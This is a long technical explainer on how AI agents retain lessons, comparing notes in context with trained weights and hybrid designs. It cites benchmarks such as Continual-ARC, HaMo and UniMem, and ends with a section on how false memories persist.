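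Lack of space can't be the whole explanation. In the version with 760 million weights, TTT-E2E's state has 88 million numbers, or 176 MB at two bytes each, while 128,000 tokens of English take up only about half a megabyte as text. The update rule is the more likely cause. The model takes one gradient step per 1,000 tokens to get better at predicting text in general, so a string that appears once and is unrelated to the text around it changes the state very little. A larger state would raise the hard limit on capacity but wouldn't necessarily fix this problem.

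At 16,000 tokens, Titans did much better than a similarly built recurrent design in Tandon and colleagues' comparison, which found the pass-key only 43% of the time. The models differed in size and training, which may explain the gap. The weakness also appeared in Google's own tests when retrieval was harder. When a text of 16,000 tokens contained several keys, Hope retrieved the right item 14.8% of the time and a transformer 61.4%.

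This is a serious weakness for the web shop. After reading two weeks of logs, such a model might predict the shop's code better but be unable to reproduce the instruction about the refunds columns.

### Saving, copying and moving the state

These models usually start each new context from the same initial state. *ATLAS* (2025), a successor to Titans, updates its memory from a window of recent tokens instead of one token at a time. The paper notes that typically no learning carries over once the memory is cleared. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues make the same point about test-time training. Hou and colleagues require continual learning to persist, so by their test such a state counts only if something preserves it.

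Saving this state is mostly an engineering problem. The harness would have to store every updated number, the recent text that attention still needs, and any tokens waiting for the next update. For Titans, it would also have to store S, the running total of surprise. If the state made up about 12% of a 70-billion-weight model, as it does in the small version of TTT-E2E, it would take up about 16 GB per conversation. That is the size of the key-value cache for about 50,000 tokens in the earlier 70-billion-weight example, so the fixed-size state would save memory only on longer histories.

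Copying a saved state gives two agents the same memory, but merging the copies after the agents have done different work is harder. Suppose one copy of the empty matrix stores the payment fact and another stores the refund fact. Averaging the two matrices gives (0.5, 0.3) for the payment tests instead of (1, 0). Adding them gives (1, 0.6), where the first number is right but the second still mixes in the database.

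A new model can't use the old state directly, because the state only works with the keys that the old model produces. If the new model represented the payment tests as (0, 1), the matrix from the example would return (−0.48, 0.8), which mostly points to the database. The new model could reread the original logs, or a developer could train it to reproduce the old model's answers, but this requires keeping the logs or the old model. A new model can read plain-text notes without either step.

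### Larger models and agents

Larger models already use simpler designs of this kind. Tandon and colleagues report that Moonshot AI tested Gated DeltaNet at large scale in its Kimi Linear model, and that Nvidia did the same for Mamba 2 in Nemotron-H. Both models mix recurrent layers with attention. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those use anything similar.

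The papers on Titans, Hope and TTT-E2E contain no tests on long agent tasks. They mostly test text prediction, short question answering and retrieval, and the Titans paper also includes some forecasting and DNA analysis. Running these models on *Continual Learning Bench*, in both its stateful and stateless modes, would be a direct test.

*Decision Titan* (2026) takes a small step towards agents by giving a Titans-style memory to one that learns from recorded attempts at a maze task. The paper reports that the agent can learn to retain instructions through the task's waiting phase, which lasted up to 100 steps in some tests. By comparison, a coding job can easily take 500 steps or more.

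## Whether written notes can replace learning in the weights

One line of text is enough to make an agent start the web shop's message queue, but text may not be able to teach the broader habit of suspecting a missing service, even in codebases nobody has written notes about. If it can, developers could avoid training the weights, along with the forgetting, regression tests and separate adapters for each customer that come with training them. Critics of note-based memory argue on theoretical grounds that notes can't teach such habits. A November 2026 experiment compared notes with trained weights on the same tasks, and its results partly supported that argument.

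### The memo argument

The argument, which appeared in 2026, treats an agent's notes as memos. A memo tells its reader something without making the reader more skilled. The argument has four steps:

1. Writing a note leaves the weights unchanged. It changes what the model reads and nothing else.
2. Even with the best notes in its context, a fixed model has a limited success rate on new combinations of things it has met separately. For some kinds of work, that rate is too low.
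3. In those cases, notes can close the gap only by including examples of most of the combinations themselves.
4. Training can teach a general rule, which also works on combinations the agent has never met and needs no notes at the time.

Lasting general skill would therefore require something that persists and learns, such as the weights or an adapter.

Suppose an agent has learned 40 lessons about software faults, and each new job involves two of them, such as a missing service and an outdated settings file. There are 780 possible pairs. If the model succeeds on 80% of new pairs and has to reach 95% overall (both rates are invented), its notes must cover 585 pairs, even if it never fails on a pair they cover. With 80 lessons, the notes must cover 2,370 of 3,160 pairs. A model that already succeeds on 95% of new pairs would meet the target without these notes.

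The conclusion about performance therefore depends on the second step, an empirical claim about particular models and kinds of work. The claim that training does better is also empirical. Defenders of the argument accept that a capable model can infer a rule from examples in its context, and that notes can contain rules or programs that work on new inputs. They would consider their claim refuted for any kind of work in which a fixed model with notes does as well on new combinations as one that learns in its weights, given equal experience and resources, but they didn't run that comparison.

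They also appeal to neuroscience. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores single experiences quickly, while the neocortex slowly extracts general patterns from them. By analogy, an agent that relies on notes would have only the fast system. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a language model has already extracted general patterns from trillions of tokens before the agent writes its first note. People disagree about whether it has to keep doing so on the job.

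By definition, a model loses an ability that depends on notes when it no longer has the notes, however well it used them. But a harness can load the same notes at the start of every session, so this matters mostly when the notes are lost, too long to load, or missed by retrieval.

### Letta's case for text

Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) came out some months before the memo argument, but it contains the most direct reply to it, which is that a change to the context can count as learning just as a change to the weights can. The post writes the agent's average loss over N tasks as

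L = (1/N) Σ ℓ((Cᵢ, θᵢ), Tᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the context the agent has when it meets task Tᵢ, θᵢ is its weights and ℓ is its loss on that task. Traditional research on continual learning reduces L by changing θ. Letta proposes changing C.

Text has practical advantages. The web shop's owner can read the line about the refunds columns, compare it with last week's version, and restore the old wording if someone has damaged it. Notes can also outlast the model, which an adapter can't. "Durable" can therefore mean that a skill survives the loss of the model or, if the skill is in the weights, that it survives the loss of the notes. An agent that works for years will probably outlast several models, which is why Letta thinks learned context can become more valuable than the weights.

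That conclusion suits a company that sells memory software. The advantages are still real, but they don't show that text is enough. The formula doesn't show this either, because it doesn't specify how far the loss can fall when only C changes. The memo argument depends on the same empirical question.

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Letta expects future agents to use both kinds of memory and to train mature lessons into the weights for efficiency. Defenders of the memo argument would keep recent events, changing facts and anything about a single user in notes. They mainly disagree about whether an agent can gain general skill before any training.

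### Twenty-five types of puzzle

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests this with the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest edition of ARC. Each type of puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. For example, one rule copies the grid onto a larger black square and draws diagonal lines from each coloured cell. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, so an agent can't do well by recalling facts about programming or medicine from its training.

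The agent works through 200 rounds. In each, it sees a new input grid and a label for the type of puzzle. It can ask for a demonstration, which is another input with its correct output, or submit an answer and find out only whether it is right. It loses one point for each demonstration and each wrong answer, with at most eight of each per round. If it fails to solve the puzzle, it loses all 16 points.

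Each of the 25 types comes up eight times, in short bursts separated by gaps of up to 141 rounds. New types appear until round 97. The input is always new, so remembering an old answer doesn't help, but an agent that remembers the rule can answer without paying anything.

Lenton and colleagues measure the share of the points budget that an agent uses, U. They also run a reset baseline, U₀, in which the same agent loses its memory before every puzzle. With perfect memory, the agent would pay as much as the baseline the first time it met each type and nothing afterwards, which gives U*. The share learned is

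L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

The simplest system tested stores every demonstration the agent buys and shows it again for free when the type returns. With GPT-6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, at high reasoning effort, this system used 21.7% of the budget. The model used 29.1% with nothing stored and would have used 2.6% with perfect memory. So L = (29.1 − 21.7)/(29.1 − 2.6) = 0.28, meaning the system saved 28% of what perfect memory would have saved.

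Models with no memory spent 3 to 16 percentage points more of the budget on return visits to a puzzle type than on first visits, so the later puzzles were evidently harder. Comparing an agent's early and later visits without the reset baseline would therefore be misleading.

After the 200 rounds, the experimenters freeze the agent and give it two tests. One has 100 new puzzles of the 25 types it has seen. The other has 100 types it has never seen, one puzzle of each. On each test, the share saved is

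S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

Remembering 25 rules helps only with the seen types. An agent can save on the unseen types only if it has become better at solving puzzles. *Continual Learning Bench* also compares agents with and without memory, but it doesn't include trained weights.

### What notes saved

Lenton and colleagues tested three harnesses: prime-agent, hermes-agent and OpenClaw. GPT-6 Luna ran in all three, while the open models GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B ran in prime-agent. The "expert guidance" in the table told the model to write a Python program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it under the puzzle's label and run it first when a puzzle of that type appeared again.

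| Model | What carries over between puzzles | Saved on seen types | Saved on unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, high effort | Notes, harnesses as shipped | −0.05 to 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Luna, high effort | Notes, with expert guidance | 0.62 to 0.72 | −0.02 to 0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Notes, harness as shipped (three runs) | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Notes, with expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 |
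| Qwen3.5-9B | Notes, harness as shipped | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Notes, with expert guidance | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Notes written by GLM, both models guided | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Trained adapter | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Only GLM's harness saved a measurable amount as shipped, even though every session began with instructions saying that the types would return with new inputs. Replaying old demonstrations did better, saving 0.37 on seen types with Qwen, 0.44 with GLM and 0.51 with GPT-6 Luna at high effort.

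Expert guidance made a large difference to the stronger models without any change to their weights. These models could keep useful notes but had not identified which notes would be useful. The same guidance produced no measurable gain for Qwen. For GPT-6 Luna in prime-agent, the saving on seen types rose from 0.35 at low reasoning effort to 0.57 at medium and 0.72 at high. How much notes help therefore depends heavily on the model that writes and reads them.

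Guided notes produced no measurable savings on unseen puzzle types. The 0.13 in the table came from GPT-6 Luna in hermes-agent and was statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the number of systems tested. This result is not surprising, because a program for one rule can't solve a puzzle with a different rule. Knowing whether notes could hold something more general than such a program would be more informative.

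Lenton and colleagues tried this in two ways. The puzzle generator builds its rules from a library of 160 small functions, so an agent that collected such functions might reuse them on new types of puzzle. They first told GLM to keep a library of small, shared functions. It stored 75, but 21 of its 25 programs each just called a single function containing the entire solution, and only one function appeared in two programs. They then gave GLM 131 functions from the original library. GLM used them in fewer than one puzzle in ten, and they saved it no work on unseen types.

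GLM solved about 96% of the unseen types without any memory, so it could clearly work out new rules. That makes this result weaker evidence than it looks for the memo argument, which predicts that a fixed model can't build new combinations from parts in its context. More than two-thirds of what GLM spent on the unseen types went on demonstrations, which a function library can't replace. The test shows that the library wasn't useful to GLM, but not that notes can't convey general skill.

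### A rule that arrived on 40 of 154 returns

GLM's ordinary notes should have helped more than they did. By the end of the 200 rounds, it had saved 106 entries, including a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzle types. But at the start of each puzzle, the harness listed at most six entries, cut each one off after a few lines, and chose them before the model saw the puzzle's type.

In 154 of the 175 cases where a type came back, GLM had already saved an entry about it, but the harness showed the entry in only 40.

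| Returns to a type with a saved entry | Number | Demonstrations bought, average | Budget used | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry shown | 40 | 0.88 | 10.6% | 40 |
| Entry not shown | 114 | 2.11 | 23.7% | 108 |

When the entry was missing, GLM spent almost as much as it did with its memory wiped (24.7% on returns). It could have searched its notes, but it looked at them on only 43 of the 154 returns. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit, because GLM had written as many as nine entries for some types, and those types may have been both more likely to appear in the list and better understood. Even so, a harness that looked up the entry after reading the label would probably have considerably reduced what GLM spent on these returns.

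The other harnesses failed at different points. In prime-agent, an entry disappears at the end of the session unless the model marks it as global. GPT-6 Luna never did so in 600 sessions, although the instructions explained it. hermes-agent loaded saved skills on nearly every return, but they mostly contained general advice about method and didn't reduce the cost. In OpenClaw, the agent must find a memory several times through its own searches before the harness copies it into the file that every session reads, and no memory met this condition.

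Asking for more notes solved only some of these problems. When the experimenters told GPT-6 Luna to write down anything that might help later, its saving on seen types in prime-agent rose to 0.42 at high effort. In OpenClaw, it wrote 47 to 84 notes per run but almost never opened the right one. At high effort, it read a note about the current type on one of 131 logged returns.

None of these failures supports the memo argument, because they are faults in saving and retrieving text, and changing the harness or its instructions can fix them.

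### The same teacher through notes and through weights

To train Qwen, Lenton and colleagues used DAgger, a method from 2011 in which a student acts and a teacher corrects it. Qwen played the puzzles in prime-agent. For each position Qwen reached, the software prompted GLM to choose an action, then trained an adapter to make Qwen give GLM's reply, including the reasoning. GLM had a page of expert advice about how to play, but Qwen was trained without it.

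Correcting Qwen in positions it reached itself is useful because some of them result from its mistakes, and a perfect example game would never show it how to recover. After each round, the software trained on all the games so far, so old types of game stayed in the training data. It kept a new adapter only if that adapter did better on held-out games, and most rounds brought no such improvement. Training cost about $1,180 for computing time and $71 for GLM's replies, or roughly $6 per puzzle.

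After training, Qwen solved 49% of the unseen types, up from 19%. It showed no measurable forgetting of types it hadn't practised for a long time. It also did better with more variety. When two users each brought 25 types of their own, the saving on unseen types rose from 0.29 to 0.40. With four users, the saving was 0.39 at first, but 0.46 when the experimenters trained a new adapter from scratch on all of their games.

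The most useful comparison gave Qwen the same teacher's help as text. GLM played all 200 rounds with expert guidance and left its programs and notes for Qwen. These are Qwen's savings:

| How GLM's teaching reached Qwen | Seen types | Unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the harness, guidance for GLM only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Notes in the harness, guidance for both | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| A letter of advice in every request | 0.25 | −0.05 |
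| All 71 saved files in every request | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Trained adapter | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Given the guidance, Qwen opened a saved program for the right type in 30 of the last 50 rounds. The program gave the correct answer in 27 of those rounds, but Qwen solved only 17. This complicates Letta's point about portability, because the files moved easily from one model to another but the weaker model often failed to use them. Switching to a stronger model, as people usually do, may cause less trouble.

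Putting all 71 files, about 89,000 tokens, into every request removed the need for retrieval. Qwen then did about as well on seen types as it did with the adapter, but still showed no measurable gain on unseen ones. GLM's instructions for the letter were to write whatever would help most on future puzzles, including unseen types, but the letter didn't help with unseen types either.

This is the best evidence for the memo argument so far. Bad retrieval can't explain the result, and GLM taught Qwen in both cases. However, the adapter received far more teaching than the letter contained. It learned from 21,047 of GLM's replies, each responding to something Qwen had done. These replies totaled 21.3 million tokens, 162 times as much as Qwen could read at once, while the letter had 1,784. Part of the adapter's advantage may be that weights can absorb far more teaching than a context can hold, which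 is still a practical reason to train.

### How far the result goes

Some of what Qwen learned was how to use the harness. Before training, it often gave replies that the harness couldn't read, and it solved fewer unseen types in prime-agent (18 of 100) than without a harness (31). The saving of 0.29 is measured against the untrained model in the harness. The untrained model without a harness used 73.2% of the budget on unseen types and the trained model used 60.4%, so by that comparison the saving is only about 0.17. On seen types, the same change of baseline reduces the saving from 0.57 to about 0.46. Training still helped, since the trained model solved well over the 31 puzzles that Qwen could solve without the harness.

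Qwen also had a much better teacher than most agents will have. GLM could already solve nearly all the unseen types, so the training mostly moved an existing skill from one model to another. An agent at the web shop usually has only its own attempts and their results to learn from. Lenton and colleagues tried two methods closer to this. Reinforcement learning stalled after a few early gains. Self-distillation, which used GLM's moves as hints, often left Qwen worse than before. The experiment shows that an adapter can hold a general skill that GLM's notes did not convey, but it doesn't show that an agent can acquire such a skill from its own work.

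Without any memory, GLM used about 23% of the budget on unseen types, far less than Qwen used after training, so a customer could gain more by choosing a better model than by training a weaker one. Nobody trained the stronger models, so we don't know how much GLM would gain from training on its own experience, or whether its notes would help as much.

Most of the runs used ARC's easiest edition. In a smaller trial on ARC-AGI-2, Kimi K3.1 Pro with expert guidance saved 0.66 on seen types and nothing on unseen ones. This matches the earlier pattern for notes, but the trial didn't include trained weights. Office work also lets more knowledge carry over than these puzzles do. The unseen test deliberately leaves no facts to remember, whereas a new job at the web shop would involve the same database, the same queue and many of the same people.

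Lenton works for Unify, which builds agent systems, and the three harnesses that did badly all come from other developers. Those developers can check the setup using the released code and records. It did have faults. Several of prime-agent's add-ons, including one for reviewing memory, failed to load. Installing them made no measurable difference in repeat runs, so their absence probably doesn't explain why prime-agent's notes helped so little.

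### Text that helped on new tasks

In the same experiment, however, the page of expert advice that GLM read while teaching also helped Qwen directly. With only that page in its context, untrained Qwen saved 0.09 on unseen types, nearly a third of what the adapter saved. It answered less often before seeing any demonstration, which helps with any rule. This shows that text can improve a fixed model's performance on tasks it hasn't seen, though a person had worked out the advice, so it isn't an example of an agent learning from its own notes.

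GLM's own notes also helped a little. The first run showed no saving on unseen types, but over three runs and many repeated tests the saving was 0.08 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.12). This is evidence against a strict reading of the memo argument, because GLM wrote the notes itself and its weights never changed.

Text can do at least as well as training for new facts, as it did in the self-distillation test on the disasters of 2025. The StateLM experiments suggest that larger models need less special training to manage their notes. If stronger models also learn more general lessons from text, the limit in the memo argument's second step will rise, and fewer kinds of work will require training.

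Defenders of the memo argument have proposed a direct test. An agent would first encounter concepts one at a time, then face tasks that combine them. Copies of the same model would use stored examples, written rules, trained weights, or a mixture of notes and training, all with equal experience and compute. The experimenters would test each copy with and without its notes. Lenton and colleagues' benchmark already scores memory-based and weight-based agents the same way, so it could supply much of the setup, but researchers would still need a strong model whose weights they can train.

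## Systems that combine notes with weight updates

Continual-ARC compared notes with trained weights, but a developer can also use both. The web shop's agent can note the fact about the message queue on its first morning and use it that afternoon. Once the logs contain enough similar cases from other codebases, the developer can train the model to suspect missing services in general. In this two-speed design, the harness records new experience at once, and the developer later trains the model only on what recurs.

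Waiting to update the weights is useful because one event rarely shows which lesson is general. After the first morning, "start the queue", "suspect a missing service" and "the payment tests fail the first time" all fit what the agent saw. The agent can correct a wrong note by editing one line, whereas a developer has to retrain the model or restore its earlier weights to undo a wrong update.

### Hippocampus and neocortex

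The design borrows from complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. In this theory, the brain's hippocampus learns quickly and its neocortex learns slowly.

Blakeman and Mareschal (2020), in *A complementary learning systems approach to temporal difference learning*, describe hippocampal learning as "pattern-separated" and neocortical learning as distributed. Separated patterns are like keys at right angles in the matrix that stored facts about payment and refund tests. Storing a second fact leaves the first intact, but nothing learned about one test carries over to the other. Distributed patterns are like overlapping keys, which let lessons carry over but also interfere. According to the theory, the neocortex limits this interference by learning slowly, while the hippocampus replays old experiences alongside new ones.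 Recordings of animals provide some evidence for replay. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items obtained from memory* describes how hippocampal activity patterns from waking behaviour recur, sped up, during rest.

For an agent, the notes and logs would correspond to the hippocampus and the weights to the neocortex. Training on old logs would correspond to the replay of memories during sleep. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) makes roughly this comparison. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) criticizes current memory systems for having "a sophisticated hippocampus and no neocortex", because nothing moves the experience they store into the weights.

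The analogy has limits. A note can contain a general rule as easily as a single event, and the hippocampus may also do some generalizing, according to *Rapid runtime learning*. Weight updates can also be fast. The system in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation* uses a second network to turn a whole session into an adapter in one pass. *EVAF* (2026), which also trains selected experience into weights, is inspired by the theory but doesn't match its own parts to brain regions. A harness can also easily keep an exact log for years, so an agent may need a second system less than a brain does.

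### The Modular Memory proposal

*Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a general design. The paper has 24 authors, grew out of a seminar on continual learning, and appeared at ICML, a large machine learning conference.

Their agent has three modules. The core model contains general knowledge and skills and can work without long-term memory. Working memory holds what the current task requires, including instructions and retrieved memories. Long-term memory keeps facts, events and experiences after the task is over. While the agent works, it fetches items from long-term memory and saves new ones. During occasional quiet periods, it replays what it has stored, trains the useful part into the core model, and compresses or deletes some of the rest.

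The case for this design is that each kind of learning makes up for a weakness of the other. A model can learn from a few examples in its context and use them immediately, but long contexts take a lot of compute and are unreliable, and a frozen model can't adapt to a fundamental change in its work. Training adapts the model and reduces lookups, but it can make the model forget things it had learned. The developer can train less often if the notes cover recent events, and the notes can stay short if the model learns the stable lessons through training.

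The paper reports no experiments. Dorovatas and colleagues expect forgetting to fall "naturally" when updates are rare, which is doubtful as a general rule. In the model with two weights, one long round of training on the new task would erase the old task as thoroughly as many short ones. Mixing in old examples protected the old task, so waiting probably helps mostly by letting a more varied set of examples accumulate. The researchers also want training to produce general skills, not just memorized episodes, but they don't settle how to ensure this. They suggest that designers' rules or learned policies could decide what to store and when to train, and they treat the agent's ability to regulate its own learning as a separate research problem.

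### HaMo's experience cards

Bi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning*, built and tested a system with both kinds of learning, called HaMo. It learns from expert trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an expert doing a task. They arrive in batches, and HaMo processes each batch in four steps:

1. A language model turns every trajectory into an "experience card" with the task, the starting situation and an outline of the solution. The harness stores all the cards.
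2. The software chooses a smaller set of trajectories for training.
3. It adds some trajectories from earlier batches as replay.
4. It trains a single adapter on this mixture, with matching cards in the model's context.

In the second step, the software finds the three cards most similar to each card in the batch. A card "covers" a task if it is among the three found for that task's card. The software first picks the card that covers the most tasks, then keeps adding the card that covers the most remaining tasks, and stops when further cards add little. Suppose card A covers tasks 1 to 4, card B covers tasks 2 to 4, and card C covers tasks 5 and 6. The software picks A and then C, because A already covers all of B's tasks.

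For each expert action, the training loss is

loss = −ln P(expert's action | task, starting situation, history, cards)

Context distillation trains a model to work without its notes, whereas HaMo leaves the cards in the context. The adapter can therefore learn how to apply a card to a new situation without memorizing it. In one shopping task, the agent had to buy caramel-flavoured wafers for less than $60, and the harness supplied a card from a task with a $70 limit. With HaMo, the agent checked the price against the new limit and looked for the right flavour before buying, while the untrained model bought hazelnut wafers.

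HaMo can delete cards once it has trained on their trajectories, but Bi and colleagues turned this off in all their experiments. They therefore tested a model trained to use its notes, rather than one that had moved lessons from the notes into its weights. The lessons also came from experts, so the agent wasn't learning from its own work.

### Three domains in sequence

In the main test, Qwen3-8B learned to do science experiments (ScienceWorld), household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), in that order and entirely in text. These are the scores out of 100 after all three stages:

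| Version | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.55 | 44.53 | 45.68 |
| Cards only | 39.41 | 47.08 | 43.42 |
| Weights only | 24.57 | 69.34 | 58.74 |
| HaMo | 52.43 | 66.79 | 59.64 |

The weights-only version scored 53.98 on ScienceWorld right after learning it, but later lost more than half of that score and finished below the untrained model. HaMo scored 52.43 both after the first stage and at the end. The weights-only version did slightly better than HaMo on ALFWorld. Cards alone made little difference, much like notes for the small Qwen model in Continual-ARC.

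Bi and colleagues leave repeated runs to future work, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The 28-point gap on ScienceWorld is much too large to be due to chance. But HaMo didn't always retain what it learned. When the tasks came in the order shopping, science, household, its ScienceWorld score fell from 55.19 to 47.42 in the last stage.

### The missing control

HaMo's better retention could come from its cards, its replay, or both, because the weights-only version had neither. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of external memory. An adapter trained with replay and no cards might also have stayed near 52 on ScienceWorld, but they didn't test one.

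Replay can have a large effect. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 100 sets of questions and answers in turn, without keeping the old examples. For replay, a copy of the model from before each update generated imitations of what it had learned. With ordinary training, the model could answer an average of 1.2% of all the questions at the end. The most consistent combination of methods raised this to 34.9%. It used replay, two penalties for departing from the earlier model, and a new adapter for each set, which the software then merged into the main weights.

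Adding replay raised retention by 9.5 to 19.3 points, depending on the dataset. It worked especially well with merging. On questions from public datasets, the separate gains from the two methods added up to 13.9 points, but using both together gained 46.9 points.

Even the 34.9% combination lost about two-thirds of the answers, although the test used the same questions as the training. All the methods also reduced general ability in maths and other subjects. A text file would have kept every answer, which is a good reason to leave isolated facts in notes. A harness that keeps its logs can also replay real examples instead of imitations. External memory could thus have helped HaMo by supplying cards during a task and old trajectories for training.

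Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniMem*, do include an adapter with replay as a control. Their system keeps examples of rare tasks in a buffer for retrieval. When enough similar requests accumulate, it trains a small, separate block of memory for them and sends later requests of that kind to the block. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on a stream of 100 language tasks:

| Model | Retrieval only | Adapter with replay | UniMem |
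|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 35.21 | 43.62 | 47.56 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 41.56 | 49.39 | 51.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.26 | 50.44 | 49.94 |

The adapter with replay achieved most of UniMem's improvement over retrieval, and with Qwen3-8B it scored slightly higher than UniMem. Turning off retrieval from the buffer lowered UniMem's average score by less than one point on a stream of 50 tasks. Only rare tasks use the buffer, though, so the average is a poor measure of how much those tasks need it. The tasks were also short language exercises, and an agent's work may depend more on stored details.

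### One adapter for each mistake

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Direction, a method that trains an adapter after a single failure. An agent that fails a task reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour. The software trains a new adapter on these examples in about a minute and a half, and the agent tries again with the adapter loaded. The adapter then goes into a library. When the agent later fails a task with a similar description, the harness can load the stored adapter for the next attempt.

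On GAIA, a set of research questions, Qwen3.6-27B solved 38.8% of 165 tasks on the first attempt and 55.8% with Self-Direction. Putting the agent's reflections in the context instead scored 10.3 points lower. This is further evidence that a model can gain more from training on a lesson than from reading it in context, here without a stronger teacher.

Some of the gain comes from retrying, because Self-Direction makes one more attempt without the adapter if the attempt with it fails. The reported average of 2.1 attempts per task suggests that about 20 of the 28 extra successes came with an adapter and about eight from the final retry. A fairer comparison also gave the ordinary agent two attempts, on 185 tasks that agent had previously failed across three benchmarks. Self-Direction solved 18.9% of these tasks on all three later encounters, about twice the 9.7% for ordinary retrying, but it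 still failed the other 81% at least once.

The lessons also helped with new tasks. With 28 adapters from easy GAIA questions, the agent's success rate on 86 harder ones rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, while a second attempt without adapters reached 43%. But an unsuitable adapter made the agent perform worse than no adapter, and one adapter trained on all the lessons did worse than separate ones. The method also requires knowing when a task has failed, and the web shop might not find out until the end of the month.

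### When new notes make old logs misleading

A system that changes both notes and weights has to coordinate the two kinds of update. Suppose the agent edits the wrong file, and the harness adds a rule to check the path first. If the failed attempt is later used for reinforcement learning, the training penalizes the model for a mistake that the rule already prevents.

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by labelling each record with the version of the skill library the agent was using. Whenever the skills change, the software discards the older records from the training data. It trains only when the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard. On a set of simulated workdays, MetaClaw raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy from 21.4% to 40.6%. New skills alone improved accuracy by at most a relative 32%, or about seven points from that starting level, so most of the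 gain came with the weight updates. If the web shop's skill files changed every day, though, the software might discard records too often to ever collect enough for training.

### A price, a preference and a debugging skill

All of these systems need a rule for choosing what to train into the weights. UniMem bases this choice on how many similar requests arrive, HaMo on how many other tasks a card resembles, and Self-Direction on whether the agent has failed and has no suitable adapter. None of these rules depends on whether a lesson will stay true.

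The price of the web shop's most popular product changes every week. The agent needs it in nearly every session, so a rule based on frequency alone would select it early for training. The price might be out of date by the time training and testing were finished. Even a note of the price could mislead the agent, so it should look up the price in the shop's database each time. A one-line note can record where to look.

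A user's preference can last for years but apply to only one person. If the owner wants refund emails kept to two sentences at most, a note can record this exactly, and the owner can delete it later. Training the preference into shared weights would shorten other customers' emails too. A preferred tone is harder to write down, and an adapter trained on drafts the owner accepted might capture it better. *Cortex* (2026) includes facts, procedures and personas in one set of tests for moving context into weights, which could help show where training is worthwhile.

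The habit of suspecting a missing service is still the best candidate for training into the weights, and it is unlikely to go out of date. But one web shop may provide only a few examples a year. A supplier could collect enough for training by pooling customers' logs, if the customers allowed it. Until then, a general note is better than nothing, even if the model doesn't always apply it.

Neuroscientists face a similar question, because the brain consolidates only some of its hippocampal memories. Sun, Advani and colleagues (*Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, 2023) used a neural network model to argue that transferring memories to the neocortex without regulation can harm generalization. A developer could apply this idea by training a trial adapter on some cases and keeping it only if it does better than a written note on other cases. An adapter trained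 on last month's price would fail on cases from later weeks. One trained on the owner's preference would help with the owner's emails but fail on other people's, so the preference should stay out of the shared weights. The debugging habit might pass on codebases from new customers. This test would need a training run for every candidate lesson, which is too much computation for most of what an agent writes down, and no less demanding way to choose exists yet. Kansal and colleagues leave the choice between weights, skill files and other parts of the harness to future research.

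## How memory errors persist, and how they are found and undone

Any rule for choosing which lessons to keep can select a false one. Suppose one of the web shop's refund tests fails about one time in five. The agent sees it fail, runs it again, and it passes, so the agent writes, "This test is flaky, ignore it," meaning that the test sometimes fails although the code is correct. But the code has a real bug that occasionally makes the shop pay twice when a customer clicks "refund" twice in quick succession. A rerun would pass four times in five whether the test or the code was at fault, so the pass gave the agent no reason to blame the test.

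### From a note to a skill

An agent that follows the note stops producing evidence against it. In the next ten sessions where the test fails, the agent ignores the failure, finishes the job and logs a success. To a model reviewing the logs between sessions, those successes look like confirmation. Such a review corrected the wrong note about Mt. Moon because the log recorded the player's location independently of the note. In the test example, the logs record only what the agent did after reading the note.

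The review might then produce a skill file for all the company's projects: "If a test fails once and passes on a rerun, treat it as flaky and continue." At the end of the month, the accounts show the double refunds. A developer searches the notes for the test's name and deletes the original line, but she misses the skill file because it doesn't mention the test.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". A stored rule shapes a run, the harness stores the run, and a model later infers the same rule from it. Deleting the rule leaves both the run and any later rules. They had agents practise household tasks, shopping and science experiments for ten rounds, then froze the memory and tested the agents on new tasks. These are averages over three models:

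| What the agent keeps | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Rules inferred from past runs | 49.0% |
| Records of past runs and rules | 49.3% |
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Records, with fresh advice written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Stored rules were better than no memory but worse than plain records. The last method also learns what sort of advice suits a task, which may explain part of its lead. The evidence that errors lead to more errors is weaker. In most settings, rules derived from apparently harmful ones were more often harmful themselves, but difficult tasks could make both look harmful. In a trial on 30 AppWorld tasks, an agent succeeded on 40% with correct skills, 23% with no skills and 20% with wrong ones. The last two figures differ by only one task, so the harm from wrong skills came mostly from not having correct ones.

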